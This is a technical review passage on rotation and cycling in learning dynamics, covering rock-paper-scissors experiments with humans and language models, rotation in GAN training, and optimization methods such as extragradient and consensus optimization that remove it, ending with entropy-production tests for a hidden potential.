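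The two main payoff tables had the same equilibrium, with 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Relative to a tie, the stable game had wins of 60, 60 and 30 and losses of 12, 12 and 6. The unstable game swapped the win and loss amounts. Near the equilibrium, the replicator equation has eigenvalues −6 ± 15.6i in the stable game and 6 ± 15.6i in the unstable one, so it predicts that play rotates at the same speed in both games but spirals inward in the stable game and outward in the unstable one.

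To distinguish cycles from noise, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible strategies. They counted how often the group's average strategy crossed this line in each direction, then divided the difference by the total number of crossings. The index is 1 if every crossing is counterclockwise, −1 if every crossing is clockwise, and near 0 if there is no consistent rotation. They tested the index across six independent sessions for each treatment.

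When players could change their strategies only gradually, the index averaged 0.86 in the stable game and 1.00 in the unstable one. In a third game, which reversed which strategies beat which, it averaged −0.94. The direction of rotation therefore depended on the payoffs, which rules out a general habit of moving around the screen in one direction.

Cycles were consistently larger in the unstable game, but they persisted in the stable one, where play remained about 0.1 from equilibrium. The unstable game's cycles did not grow to the edges, although the replicator equation predicts that they would. They stayed smaller even than the cycle predicted for players who always move toward the best response. Cason and colleagues suggest that players respond imprecisely, and that large adjustments can keep cycles going in the stable game. As the eigenvalues would suggest, cycle speed did not differ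 significantly between the two games.

When all players instead chose at the same time, once every nine seconds, the stable game showed no significant rotation. With only pure strategies allowed, the group crossed the line about once per three-minute period, so the index had little power to detect a cycle. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) argue in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* that the counting method also contained two mathematical errors. After correcting them and moving the line across the whole strategy space, they found significant cycles in these treatments too.

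A larger experiment found cycles with simultaneous choices. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, with new random pairs every round, and players saw only the result of their own match. Players earned *a* for a win, 1 for a tie and nothing for a loss. Relative to a tie, *w* = *a* − 1 and *l* = 1, so the game is neutral at *a* = 2. The researchers set *a* to 1.1, 2, 4, 9 and 100.

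Wang and colleagues measured the angle through which the group moved around the center each round and added up the angles, so that random movements in opposite directions tended to cancel. Distance from equilibrium would have been a poor measure, because when six players choose at random, the share choosing each move has a standard deviation of about 0.19, enough to hide a small cycle.

The researchers excluded one group whose members rarely changed their choice. Of the remaining 59 groups, 48 had a net rotation in the expected direction, from rock to paper to scissors. The average speed ranged from one turn every 32 rounds at a = 1.1 to one every 55 rounds at a = 100. Rotation was significant for all five payoffs and slightly faster in the second half of the experiment, so it wasn't just a brief effect of learning the game.

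The payoffs had no significant effect on the speed of rotation, which is evidence against a simple replicator model in which players respond to the money at stake. The researchers lowered the exchange rate as a rose, but w + l in cash still nearly doubled between the lowest and highest values of a, so the rotation should have sped up. The speed can't test the predicted effect of the payoffs on damping, which is large. By the formula for the eigenvalues, each turn should enlarge a small displacement about twentyfold at a = 1.1 but shrink it to about 3% of its size at a = 100.

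### Cycling without climbing payoffs

Wang and colleagues found a simpler explanation in how players reacted to their last result. Players usually repeated a choice after winning, and for most payoff values they were more likely to change after losing. When rock is common, paper players win often and tend to keep playing paper, while scissors players lose often and tend to switch. Paper therefore gains on scissors, and the group moves from rock toward paper.

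This model used the measured probabilities of staying or switching after a win, tie or loss, and had no other parameters. It predicted average speeds of 0.017 to 0.035 turns per round, compared with observed averages of 0.018 to 0.031. A model in which players react only to their own last choice predicted almost no rotation, with speeds between −0.008 and 0.005.

According to *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), the group can cycle even if individual players switch equally often in both directions, as long as their chance of staying depends on the last result. The experiment establishes rotation, but the review leaves open whether players' reactions to the last result come from some deeper learning process.

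None of this showed in players' average choices, which were close to the equilibrium at 36% rock, 33% paper and 32% scissors. Averages were more informative in the unstable game of Cason and colleagues, where play averaged over time was closer to the average around the predicted best-response cycle (24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors) than to the equilibrium.

### Language models as players

Recent experiments with language models provide less evidence about group cycles, because most test a model against a programmed opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), models played 40 rounds against an algorithm. The researchers relabelled the choices because models can favor particular names or numbers. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used bots with exploitable patterns and concluded that leading models track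 their opponents in more sophisticated ways than people do. A win scored 3 and a loss scored −1, so a replicator population would spiral in. But when one player is a bot with a fixed pattern, a cycle in the record may come from the bot.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) comes closer. Six models played 50 rounds against each other and against themselves, and the analysis measured how often each model repeated its last choice, switched to the one that beats it, or switched to the one that loses to it. These rates can't show that the models are causing one another to cycle, because a model that always switches to the choice that beats its last one will cycle through rock, paper and scissors every three rounds, whatever its opponent does.

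Poor randomization is another possible explanation for patterns in a model's play. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models could work out the correct mixed strategy but failed to carry it out. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), alignment-trained models did worse than base models against an adversary that knew their move probabilities, because their choices were more predictable. Researchers could separate these habits from mutual adaptation by repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment with groups of models and comparing the rotation they observe with what each model's own switching habits would produce.

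## Measuring rotation in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator scores samples and learns to tell generated ones from real data, while the generator learns to fool it. In the late 2010s GANs were a leading way to generate images, but their training often failed, so researchers had a practical reason to find out whether the two networks were circling each other.

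### Two losses, one field

In the original GAN, both networks use the same function L(θ, ψ), where θ and ψ are the weights of the generator and the discriminator. L is the average of f(score) over generated samples plus the average of f(−score) over real ones, with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). The discriminator climbs L by giving generated samples high scores, and the generator descends it:

dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ

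dψ/dt = ∂L/∂ψ

Because one network descends L while the other climbs it, the combined field is not the gradient of L. Its cross derivatives are −∂²L/∂θ∂ψ and +∂²L/∂θ∂ψ, so its Jacobian is symmetric, as a gradient field's must be, only if neither network's gradient depends on the other's weights. Many GANs give the generator a different, "non-saturating" loss. The cross derivatives are then no longer exact opposites, but they still need not be equal.

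Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split the Jacobian J of such a field into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

In the original GAN, S contains each network's own second derivatives and A contains the interaction between the two networks. A game is a potential game if A = 0 at every state, and Balduzzi and colleagues call it a Hamiltonian game if S = 0 at every state.

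If v is the field, ½|v|² changes at the rate vᵀJv. The antisymmetric part A of J contributes nothing to this rate because Av is perpendicular to v, and in a Hamiltonian game the symmetric part S is zero. So ½|v|² is a constant of motion, and the players' joint state moves at constant speed.

Hamiltonian games and zero-sum games are different classes. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, the players minimize x(y − b) and −(x − a)y. These losses don't sum to zero, but the game is Hamiltonian and the players circle the point (a, b). In another example, the players minimize x² + y² and −(x² + y²). These losses sum to zero, but the game is a potential game.

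### Splitting the Jacobian does not split the game

S and A describe the field near one state. They are generally not the Jacobians of two separate games. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* notes that most games are not the sum of a potential game and a Hamiltonian game.

This is because Hamiltonian games are very restricted. If the Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere, the second derivative ∂²vᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ changes sign when we swap i and j but not when we swap j and k, so it must be zero. The field is then linear, and A is the same at every state. Adding a potential game leaves A unchanged, so a game that rotates faster in some places than in others cannot be the sum of a Hamiltonian game and a potential game. Legacci and colleagues point out that the potential and harmonic parts of a finite game, by contrast, are themselves games.

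*On the Decomposition of Differential Game* instead separates out a part of the dynamics that preserves volume. Volume-preserving games include every Hamiltonian game and many others. Their trajectories are Poincaré recurrent if they stay bounded, but they can also drift to infinity. Preserving volume doesn't require rotation. In the x² + y² example, the motion dx/dt = −2x, dy/dt = 2y preserves area and is also a gradient flow. The first of the paper's two decompositions requires payoffs whose squares have a finite integral over the whole space. Even the payoff xy fails this condition, so the result does not apply directly to ordinary GAN losses.

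### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to one parameter per network. All the real data are at 0. The generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator gives x the score ψx. Then L = f(ψθ) + f(0), and the equations are

dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ)ψ

dψ/dt = f′(ψθ)θ.

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. Since f′(0) = 1/2, the Jacobian there has rows (0, −1/2) and (1/2, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±i/2. Because these are purely imaginary, the parameters neither approach the equilibrium nor move away from it in the linear approximation. The same is true under the full equations, where θ² + ψ² changes at the rate −2f′θψ + 2f′θψ = 0, so training follows a circle forever.

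When the generator reaches the data at θ = 0, the discriminator's slope ψ is at its steepest, so it pushes the generator past the data. The slope must then change sign before the generator can return.

S is zero at the equilibrium but not elsewhere, so the game is not Hamiltonian, even though every trajectory is a circle. Knowing S and A at one state is therefore not enough to predict the motion far from it.

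A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. In this example the penalty is γψ²/2, which adds −γψ to the second equation. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4).

The eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive γ, so training converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium and the steps are small enough. With γ = 0.6, the eigenvalues are −0.3 ± 0.4i and training spirals inward. At γ = 1, the imaginary parts vanish. Increasing the penalty further slows convergence. With γ = 2.6, the eigenvalues are −0.1 and −2.5, so one direction converges only a fifth as fast as at γ = 1.

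Mescheder and colleagues describe the field at γ = 1 as free of rotation near the equilibrium. They are right that trajectories stop spiralling, but the penalty changes only S. The antisymmetric part is the same for every γ, so the field still fails the symmetry test.

Finite steps make a weak penalty less effective. If both networks update at once with no penalty, each step of size h multiplies a small distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²/4). A penalty γ below 1 can overcome this growth only if h is less than 4γ, so γ = 0.01 requires a step below 0.04. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, identified eigenvalues with zero real parts or large imaginary parts as obstacles to convergence. Updating the networks in turn instead of together stops the outward drift for moderate step sizes, but they still circle the equilibrium.

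How far the example applies to larger GANs depends partly on the data. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof that training without a penalty converges near equilibrium if the data spread over the whole space and certain other conditions hold. Images probably occupy a much thinner set, so the discriminator can keep a slope in directions the data do not cover. For this case, Mescheder and colleagues prove local convergence with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at either real or generated samples. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that training starts near equilibrium.

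### Measurements on trained networks

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether rotation occurs in practice. They trained GANs on a mixture of two bell curves, on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10's small color photographs. On each dataset they tried the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP, which penalizes the discriminator when the length of its gradient differs from 1, rather than from 0. These networks are small by current standards.

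At the best-performing weights, the gradients were small, so training was close to a rest point. Berard and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalues of the combined Jacobian using Jacobian-vector products, and many had large imaginary parts. With the non-saturating loss, the complex eigenvalues were concentrated near the imaginary axis, where rotation is damped only weakly. With WGAN-GP, they extended further into the stable region, although WGAN-GP does not converge in the two-parameter example.

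Most rest points appeared stable, but the researchers computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, so they could have missed a slow instability. At least one model had clearly unstable eigenvalues and still performed about as well as the stable models.

They also introduced the path-angle plot, which needs only first derivatives. The plot shows the cosine of the angle between the update direction and a straight line that runs from the initial weights to the trained weights and a little beyond. If the field only attracts, the cosine changes sign at the trained weights, because updates beyond them point back. If the field only rotates, updates are perpendicular to the line except near the trained weights. There the line slightly misses the true rest point and runs along the circular motion, which produces a bump in the plot.

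The trained GANs showed this bump, usually together with a change of sign. Berard and colleagues report no bump for an ordinary minimization problem, but a gradient field can produce one. For example, for descent on x²/2 + 0.9xy + y²/2, the cosine along the line y = 1, from left to right, rises from about 0.74 to 1 before changing sign, because the function curves much more steeply along one diagonal than the other. The complex eigenvalues are therefore stronger evidence of rotation than the plots.

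At many of these points, the generator could have lowered its own loss by moving in some directions with the discriminator held fixed, so the networks were not at a local Nash equilibrium. The generator still produced good samples.

A small zero-sum game shows how such a point can be stable. Let L = −θ²/2 + 2θψ − ψ², with the generator descending and the discriminator climbing:

dθ/dt = θ − 2ψ

dψ/dt = 2θ − 2ψ

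At the origin, the generator is at a maximum of its own loss, but the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.3i, so both players spiral in. If the generator moves away, the discriminator responds in a way that raises the generator's loss. If the discriminator always reached its best response, ψ = θ, the generator's loss would be θ²/2, which is smallest at the origin. Checking each network's loss separately would therefore reject a point that is a sensible outcome of training the two together.

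### Other causes of oscillation

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists cycling, divergence and mode collapse as separate forms of GAN instability. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. It may then jump from one kind to another as the discriminator learns to detect each one, which can look like cycling.

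Mode collapse can also occur when training is stable. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained small GANs on images of 1,000 distinct kinds. With gradient penalties on both real and generated samples, the classic loss trained stably but covered only 693 kinds. A "relativistic" loss, which compares each generated sample's score with that of a real one, covered all 1,000. With the penalty on real samples alone, training diverged under both losses. The proof of local convergence does not rule this out, because it applies only near equilibrium and the networks are far from equilibrium early in training.

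**Oscillating losses.** Letcher and colleagues point out that GAN losses are a poor guide to image quality. They are also a poor guide to rotation. On a small circle of radius r in the two-parameter example, L varies by about r²/4 on either side of −1.386 and completes two cycles per lap. At r = 0.1 the variation is 0.0025, which noise from random batches could easily hide. The same noise can make the losses fluctuate when there is no rotation.

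If the networks oscillate only because large steps overshoot a minimum, a low enough learning rate stops the oscillation. Rotation persists, but halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps per cycle, from about 126 at a learning rate of 0.1 to 251 at 0.05 in the two-parameter example. If the oscillation comes from momentum with little friction, halving the learning rate multiplies the number of steps per cycle by only about 1.4.

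The cause of oscillation can be hard to diagnose. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained an image generator whose quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined. Meanwhile, the discriminator's average margin between real and generated images barely changed. The discriminator received image features through a random mixing that stayed fixed during training. When the researchers substituted a new mixing, the margin fell from about 5 to about 0, so the discriminator's judgments depended on the original mixing. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. This suggests that the two networks were adapting to the fixed mixing, although it doesn't rule out some rotation as well.

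### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that diffusion models have replaced GANs as the dominant method for generating high-quality images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted data. It is trained by ordinary regression, with no second network that changes in response, and Mao and colleagues count the resulting stability among its advantages.

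Huang and colleagues combined the relativistic loss and both penalties with a modern architecture, and removed many of the tricks earlier GANs relied on. On photographs of faces, their model had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

Step size still matters at larger scales. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) found that larger models often diverged with the settings used for smaller ones. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the network's width prevented this. The largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), by the same researchers, lowered the FID to 1.56.

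Other generators that need only one pass through the network have since scored better on the same test. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) reports 1.19 for a model that first learns to remove noise. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) reports a score below 1.1 using regression toward fixed targets. GANs trained from scratch are competitive but no longer lead. These scores measure the images, so they don't show how much rotation remains in training.

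Adversarial training is now a common way to speed up diffusion models, which can need dozens or hundreds of passes to make one image. Distillation trains a faster student model from a slower teacher, and a discriminator can compare the student's output with real images or with the teacher's output. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes GAN losses as widely used for this. The discriminator is often a frozen copy of a diffusion model with small trainable parts added.

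Many of these methods combine the adversarial loss with one that pulls the student toward the teacher. *StocBench* (2026) gives the teacher's loss a weight λ and the adversarial loss 1 − λ. In the two-parameter example, adding a teacher's loss of θ²/2 with these weights gives eigenvalues with real part −λ/2 as long as training still spirals. At λ = 0.5 the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.25i, so the teacher damps the rotation without a gradient penalty. If the teacher's target is slightly wrong, the generator still settles on the real data, because the discriminator keeps a slope that cancels the error.

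The target can also move. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) pulls the generator toward a moving average of its own past and proves that this also makes the two-parameter example converge.

In Li and colleagues' *ROAD*, the student starts as a copy of the diffusion model and then learns from a single adversarial loss, with no further use of the teacher. With SDXL, a text-to-image model, the student reached an FID of 11.03 in one step, better than the original model achieves in many steps. It matched the best score of DMD2, a more complex distillation method, in about a ninth of the computing time. Keeping training stable still required controlling the discriminator. Training collapsed when the discriminator's trainable part was a standard transformer with no limit on how strongly it could amplify changes in its input.

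## Removing rotation from training, and what is optimized afterwards

A gradient penalty stabilizes a GAN by changing the discriminator's loss. Several other methods change the rule that turns gradients into updates, and they also apply to other games. In the simplest game for comparing them, one player chooses a number x to minimize xy, and the other chooses a number y to maximize it. The players' field is v = (−y, x), and its trajectories are circles around the origin, which is the only equilibrium.

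### Taking turns and averaging

As in matching pennies, each simultaneous step of size η multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 139 steps.

If the players take turns instead, y responds to the new value of x:

x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx_new

Alternating steps require no extra computation and stop the outward drift. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, find that these steps conserve a quantity, which in this game is x² + y² − ηxy. The players therefore stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium when the step size η is below 2. At η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%.

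With alternating steps, the players never reach the equilibrium, but their average position converges to it. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that after t steps of size η the average is at a distance of order 1/(ηt) from the equilibrium. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, that is at most about 2% of the starting distance. Averaging doesn't make simultaneous steps converge. After 1,000 simultaneous steps of the same size, the players are 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started, and their average is 1.4 times as far.

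Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which makes the proof harder. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, prove the same rate for every finite two-player zero-sum game and every starting point, if the steps are small enough. The permitted step size is smaller if the equilibrium rarely uses some action. For example, if one player in matching pennies starts with a 75% chance of heads, the other starts with 50%, and the step size is 0.1, the total that the two players could gain by switching from their current strategies to best responses never falls below 0.5. The same total for their average strategies is at most 0.0125 after 1,000 steps.

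### Looking ahead

The extragradient method makes the current strategies converge, not just their average. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the resulting state, then returns and uses that gradient for the real step. With z = (x, y), the rule is

z_trial = z + ηv(z)

z_new = z + ηv(z_trial).

Because the field rotates, the gradient at the trial point is directed slightly inward. Each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), so at η = 0.1 the distance halves in about 139 steps. The method converges in this game for any η below 1 and is fastest near 0.71, where the distance halves in about five steps. Each step requires two gradient evaluations.

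Optimistic gradient steps avoid the second evaluation by reusing the previous gradient:

z_{t+1} = z_t + 2ηv(z_t) − ηv(z_{t−1}).

The rule assumes that the gradient will change in the next step as it did in the last one. A calculation in *Interaction Matters* (2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2, so at η = 0.1 the distance halves in about 137 steps. The upper limit on the step size is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is lower than for extragradient.

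Gidel and colleagues note that Nesterov momentum, a standard way to speed up descent, does not converge in this game. In their GAN experiments on CIFAR-10, lookahead and averaging improved two standard measures of image quality by 4–6%.

### Adding a pull toward rest

Two other methods compute the correction from the Jacobian J. With S and A as its symmetric and antisymmetric parts, the directions of motion are, to first order:

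- extragradient and optimism: v + ηSv + ηAv
- consensus optimization: v − γSv + γAv
- symplectic gradient adjustment: v + λAv

In the xy game, S is zero and Av = (−x, −y), which points straight at the equilibrium. All the methods add this pull, but extragradient and optimism limit its strength to the step size, while the other two let us choose it. With γ or λ equal to 1 and steps of 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium halves in seven steps instead of 139.

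Mescheder and colleagues introduced consensus optimization in *The Numerics of GANs*. The method subtracts γL from both players' payoffs, where L = ½|v|². The field v is zero at every rest point, so L measures how far the players are from rest. They prove that the method converges locally to an equilibrium of a zero-sum game if the Jacobian there is invertible and the steps are small enough. Each update requires differentiating through a gradient, which is called double backpropagation. On a toy problem with eight clusters of data, ordinary training jumped from cluster to cluster, while consensus optimization converged to the right distribution.

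The correction gives the players a common goal, making L small, which the designer added separately from their original payoffs. Since L is zero at every rest point, minimizing it does not favor good rest points over bad ones. Letcher and colleagues show the danger with two players who both minimize −κ(x² + y²)/2. Once γ exceeds 1/κ, consensus optimization takes them to the origin, where their loss is highest. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that the method can add unwanted points of attraction to GAN training. With small batches of data, noise also makes the squared length of a gradient too large on average, so the penalty also favors weights where the gradient is less noisy.

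Letcher and colleagues propose symplectic gradient adjustment, which leaves out the S term and so does not change the dynamics of a potential game. Each step takes two Jacobian-vector products, about as much computation as two more passes of backpropagation. Near a stable rest point, the method converges for small enough steps if λ is between 0 and 4/κ, where κ is now the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. Under these conditions, L falls along the adjusted direction, so the process again reduces the size of the field.

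This method can also converge to a point where each player's choice maximizes their own loss, given the other's choice. The origin is such a point when the players minimize −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy, with ε small and positive. Without the adjustment, the players slowly spiral away from the origin, but with λ above ε they spiral into it. Letcher and colleagues reduce this risk by reversing the sign of λ when the field appears to be repelling. Extragradient also converges to the origin when ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1.

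### A reference strategy that moves

Regularization toward a reference strategy penalizes each player for moving away from a reference point (a, b), which is held fixed. In the xy game, x minimizes xy + τ(x − a)²/2 and y maximizes xy − τ(y − b)²/2. The penalties damp the rotation, so ordinary simultaneous steps converge if the step size η is below 2τ/(1 + τ²). Each step needs only one gradient evaluation.

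But the players converge to the equilibrium of the penalized game, not the original one. Its distance from the origin is τ/√(1 + τ²) times that of the reference, or 71% of it when τ = 1. The remedy is to move the reference to the point the players have reached and repeat. Ten such moves with τ = 1 reduce the distance to about 3% of its initial value. A weaker penalty makes each move reduce the distance more but slows learning between moves. With τ = 0.1, each move reduces the distance by 90%, but at η = 0.1 the players need 139 steps to get halfway to each new rest point.

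Moving the reference from z to the new rest point is the same as taking a step of size 1/τ with the gradient at the step's own endpoint:

z_new = z + (1/τ)v(z_new).

Numerical analysts call this an implicit step. Gidel et al. and Lazarsfeld et al. both explain extragradient as an approximation to it. The moving reference therefore works for the same reason as lookahead, but it takes a much larger step and solves for the endpoint more accurately.

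DeepNash, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, used this approach to learn Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. Its penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio of an action's current probability to its reference probability. Nan and colleagues describe its play as expert-level. DeepNash's neural networks solve each regularized game only approximately, so the calculation for xy shows why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

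During each phase, the players approach the equilibrium of a regularized game, not the minimum of a shared function. The regularization penalties leave the rotational component unchanged, as the gradient penalty for GANs does.

### Noise

Noise affects lookahead more than it affects ordinary descent. Suppose every gradient evaluation in the xy game has an independent error with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Extragradient settles into random motion around the equilibrium, at a typical distance of about 1.4σ. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changes this distance, because the inward pull and the variance added by noise at each step are both proportional to η². Smaller steps do reduce the remaining error for descent on x²/2.

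A longer trial step helps because it strengthens the pull toward the equilibrium without adding much noise. With a trial step of 0.5 and a real step of 0.01, the typical distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.16σ. Averaging also helps, because the average of noisy alternating steps still converges to the equilibrium, with an error roughly proportional to 1/√t.

### Guarantees for the current strategies

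Last-iterate convergence is convergence of the players' current strategies rather than their average. In *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (December 2024), Legacci and colleagues prove it for harmonic games with any number of players. The players use a regularized learning method, such as exponential weights, with an added trial step. The trial step can use a fresh payoff evaluation, the previous one, or a mixture of the two. Play converges to the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point if the learning rates are below a limit that depends on the game. For exponential weights in matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, the limit is 1/8. At that rate, each player's total regret never exceeds about 11.

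The proof did not establish how fast play converges. In October 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that the error shrinks geometrically for extragradient and optimistic versions of exponential weights and some related rules, under a mild condition on the game. The guaranteed rate is proportional to η², and the proof requires η to be at most 1/880. In the xy game, extragradient with η = 1/880 would take about 1.1 million steps to halve the distance to the equilibrium, so the theorem is a poor guide to choosing a step size.

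These results assume that players can compute the expected payoff of every action. With bandit feedback, players see only the payoff of the action they took, and the known guarantees give slower convergence. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) obtains an error of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds when players also see their opponent's actions. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) obtains roughly t^(−1/4) without that information. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds at the first rate and 10,000 times at the second.

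The slower method adapts a 2025 framework by Cai and colleagues in which players stay close to the running average of an ordinary learning algorithm's output. The average converges, so the strategies the players use converge too.

*Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) obtains last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games without regularization, using Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which players shift probability toward actions that beat their current average payoff. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), the best possible rate of last-iterate convergence is not fully understood even for two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs are linear in each player's strategy.

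### Convergence without a shared objective

In the xy game, extragradient reduces x² + y² at every step. This function doesn't measure a common interest, because the game is zero-sum and the players have none. The players also still rotate around the equilibrium. At η = 0.1, they complete a lap every 62 steps, and each lap brings them 27% closer to it. The continuous-time version of extragradient has complex eigenvalues, so it is not a gradient flow in any smooth metric defined at the equilibrium.

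With rotation removed, learning reduces a distance to equilibrium that does not depend on how good the equilibrium is for the players. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that when a harmonic game has many equilibria, play converges to the one nearest its starting point, among those that satisfy the harmonic condition. They measure nearness by a weighted divergence that depends on the learning rule. Payoffs determine where the equilibria are, but play doesn't favor equilibria with higher payoffs.

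In a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, both players do best if both cooperate, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, ran optimistic gradient learning on this game 30 times and found an average final cooperation probability of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Those figures imply that nearly every run ended with a probability close to 0 or 1, and that about 60% of runs reached the better equilibrium.

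Changing the step size can show whether a training run that already uses a correction depends on it to converge. When the extragradient step size is halved from 0.1 to 0.05, the number of steps needed to halve the distance to the solution rises from 139 to 555 in the xy game, but only from about 7 to 14 for a player descending x²/2. A fourfold increase indicates that the correction is producing all the convergence. If the number only doubles, that indicates the uncorrected field also converges, but it may still rotate, so we would need the symmetry test to find out whether it has a potential.

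### When an average is enough

Computing an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum payoff table usually doesn't require removing the rotation. Alternating steps with a running average use one gradient evaluation per player and tolerate noise. In the xy game with η = 0.1, the average is at least as close to equilibrium as optimistic steps for most of the first 700 steps. Optimistic steps get closer after that because their error shrinks geometrically, so they are the better choice when gradients are exact and the answer must be very precise.

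A good average strategy is not enough if the current strategy will face an opponent who can adapt to it. Averaging also loses its guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games, because in other games low regret leads only to coarse correlated equilibria.

Averaging a neural network's weights over training can give different results from mixing the outputs of networks saved along the way. Suppose half of the real data are at −1 and half at 1, and a generator that outputs a single number θ keeps swinging between these values. The average of θ is 0, which never occurs in the data. If we instead save copies of the generator during training and pick one at random for each sample, the outputs match the data, but we have to store and run many networks. If we can use only one network, a correction that makes the current weights converge is worth the extra computation, but we still have to check the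 quality of the point they reach.

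## Testing for a hidden potential from observed trajectories

Sometimes we have only a noisy record of a process, without its equations or a program we can probe. Noise keeps the state moving, so we can't test for a potential by waiting to see whether the state comes to rest. We can instead check whether the record has the same statistics when we play it backward.

The test requires a steady state, in which the probability of each state no longer changes. The probability current is the net flow of probability through a state. If this current is zero everywhere, the process obeys detailed balance, so every transition is as frequent as its reverse. Steady probabilities do not guarantee detailed balance, because a state can gain as much probability from one neighbor as it loses to another.

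Entropy production measures the distance from detailed balance. Let Pᵢⱼ be the fraction of all recorded steps that go from state i to state j. If the next state depends only on the current one, the entropy production per step is

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼᵢ).

This is the average rate at which we gain evidence that the record is running forward rather than backward. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base 2.

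Suppose a record contains 300 jumps among three states. For each pair of states, 60 jumps follow the order 1→2→3→1 and 40 go the other way. The estimated entropy production is then 0.2 log 1.5, or about 0.081 nats per jump. A system with no preferred direction would also give a positive estimate, about 0.007 on average, because chance makes the counts unequal. But it would produce a total imbalance as large as 180 to 120 in fewer than one record in 1,000.

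### Even pulls and uneven noise

For continuous variables, the simplest case is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which has a linear drift −Bx and constant Gaussian noise with covariance 2D per unit time. Let S be the covariance of x in the steady state. The drift reduces this covariance at the rate BS + SBᵀ and the noise adds 2D, so

BS + SBᵀ = 2D.

Godrèche and Luck (2018), in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, write BS = D + Q. The equation above then makes Q antisymmetric. The current combines the drift with the tendency of noise to spread probability from crowded states to emptier ones, and its velocity is

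−Bx + DS⁻¹x = −QS⁻¹x.

The current is zero if and only if Q = 0, which means S = B⁻¹D. Because S is symmetric, B⁻¹D = D(Bᵀ)⁻¹. Multiplying by B on the left and Bᵀ on the right gives DBᵀ = BD, so BD is symmetric. Conversely, if BD is symmetric, S = B⁻¹D solves the steady-state equation, and because that equation has only one solution, the current is zero.

The condition is equivalent to D⁻¹B being symmetric, which means that the drift is a gradient in the metric D⁻¹. The test therefore checks for a potential in this metric only. The size of the short-term fluctuations determines D, so the metric cannot be chosen afterwards to fit the motion.

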